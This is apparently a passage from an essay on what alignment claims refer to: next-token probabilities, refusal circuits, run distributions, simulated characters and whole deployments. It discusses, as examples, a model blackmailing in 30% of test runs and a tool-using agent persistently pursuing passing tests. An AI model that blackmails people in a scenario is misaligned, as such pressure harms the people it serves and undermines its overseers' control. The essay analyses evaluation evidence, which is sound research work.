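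Experiments can't decide between these definitions, but they do bear on alignment claims. In the coin test, the bias toward the pleasant task was already in the next-token probabilities, so the researchers could measure it without sampling any text. A disposition can therefore be measured in a pass from which nobody samples, but an act requires sampling. A network that processes a description of blackmail and assigns a high probability to the next line of the threat has not threatened anyone. Counting such passes as misbehavior would mean that any model able to follow a crime novel misbehaves.

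### Four sentences and what would make them true

The claim "this circuit causes refusal" is about the mechanism in a particular network. A circuit is a group of connected parts inside the network. The claim is not about the next-token function, because two networks can compute the same function by different steps, and the circuit might exist in only one of them. The claim is true if changing the circuit, with the rest of the network left alone, changes how the network responds to requests it would otherwise refuse. This effect usually concerns whole replies, so the evidence has to include runs as well. A change in the probability of "Sorry" would be weaker evidence, because a model can open with an apology and then comply. The claim does not imply that the circuit is the only cause of refusal, or that it works in every language and format.

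"It blackmails in 30% of runs" is a claim about a run distribution. It is true if 30% of runs with the stated scenario, decoder and scaffold contain blackmail as defined, whatever the model's motives and whether a character or something behind it wrote the threat. Because the claim covers only that scenario, it doesn't support "it is the kind of assistant that blackmails people", which is about a character and predicts behavior in other scenarios. Supporting that claim requires tests that separately vary the leverage, the threat to the model and the style of the story.

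Whether "next-token predictors have no goals" is true depends on what it describes. It is true of the next-token function, which pairs contexts with probabilities and, like a multiplication table, doesn't pursue anything. It is also roughly true of pretraining, because the pretraining loss doesn't reward a model for steering a text toward some outcome. But it doesn't follow that a system built from such a predictor has no goals, which is the conclusion people usually want to draw. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that in a loop with tools, next-token prediction can implement a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. If an agent keeps trying new approaches until its tests pass, we can predict what it will do when the next one fails by describing it as having the goal of passing the tests.

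*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) asks why someone who reduces a model to "just a next-token predictor" should stop at tokens, when the computer is only crunching numbers. The natural answer is that "next-token predictor" is more informative, because training rewarded the network for predicting tokens. But by that standard, if developers have also rewarded a model for finished programs and solved problems, its description should mention those too. Whether its goals persist from one conversation to the next, or conflict with its developers' goals, is a separate question that can't be settled by labeling the training method.

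Finally, "this deployment is safe" can only be true of the whole system, including its users, permissions and connections. It requires the expected harm over some period to be acceptably low, and people have to decide what is acceptable. Facts about the other objects, such as low rates of harmful behavior in realistic tests or a mechanism that researchers understand, are evidence for the claim. None is sufficient alone, because the same weights could later be connected to a database with no backup, where a mistake would do more harm. A single serious incident can be enough to withdraw the claim.
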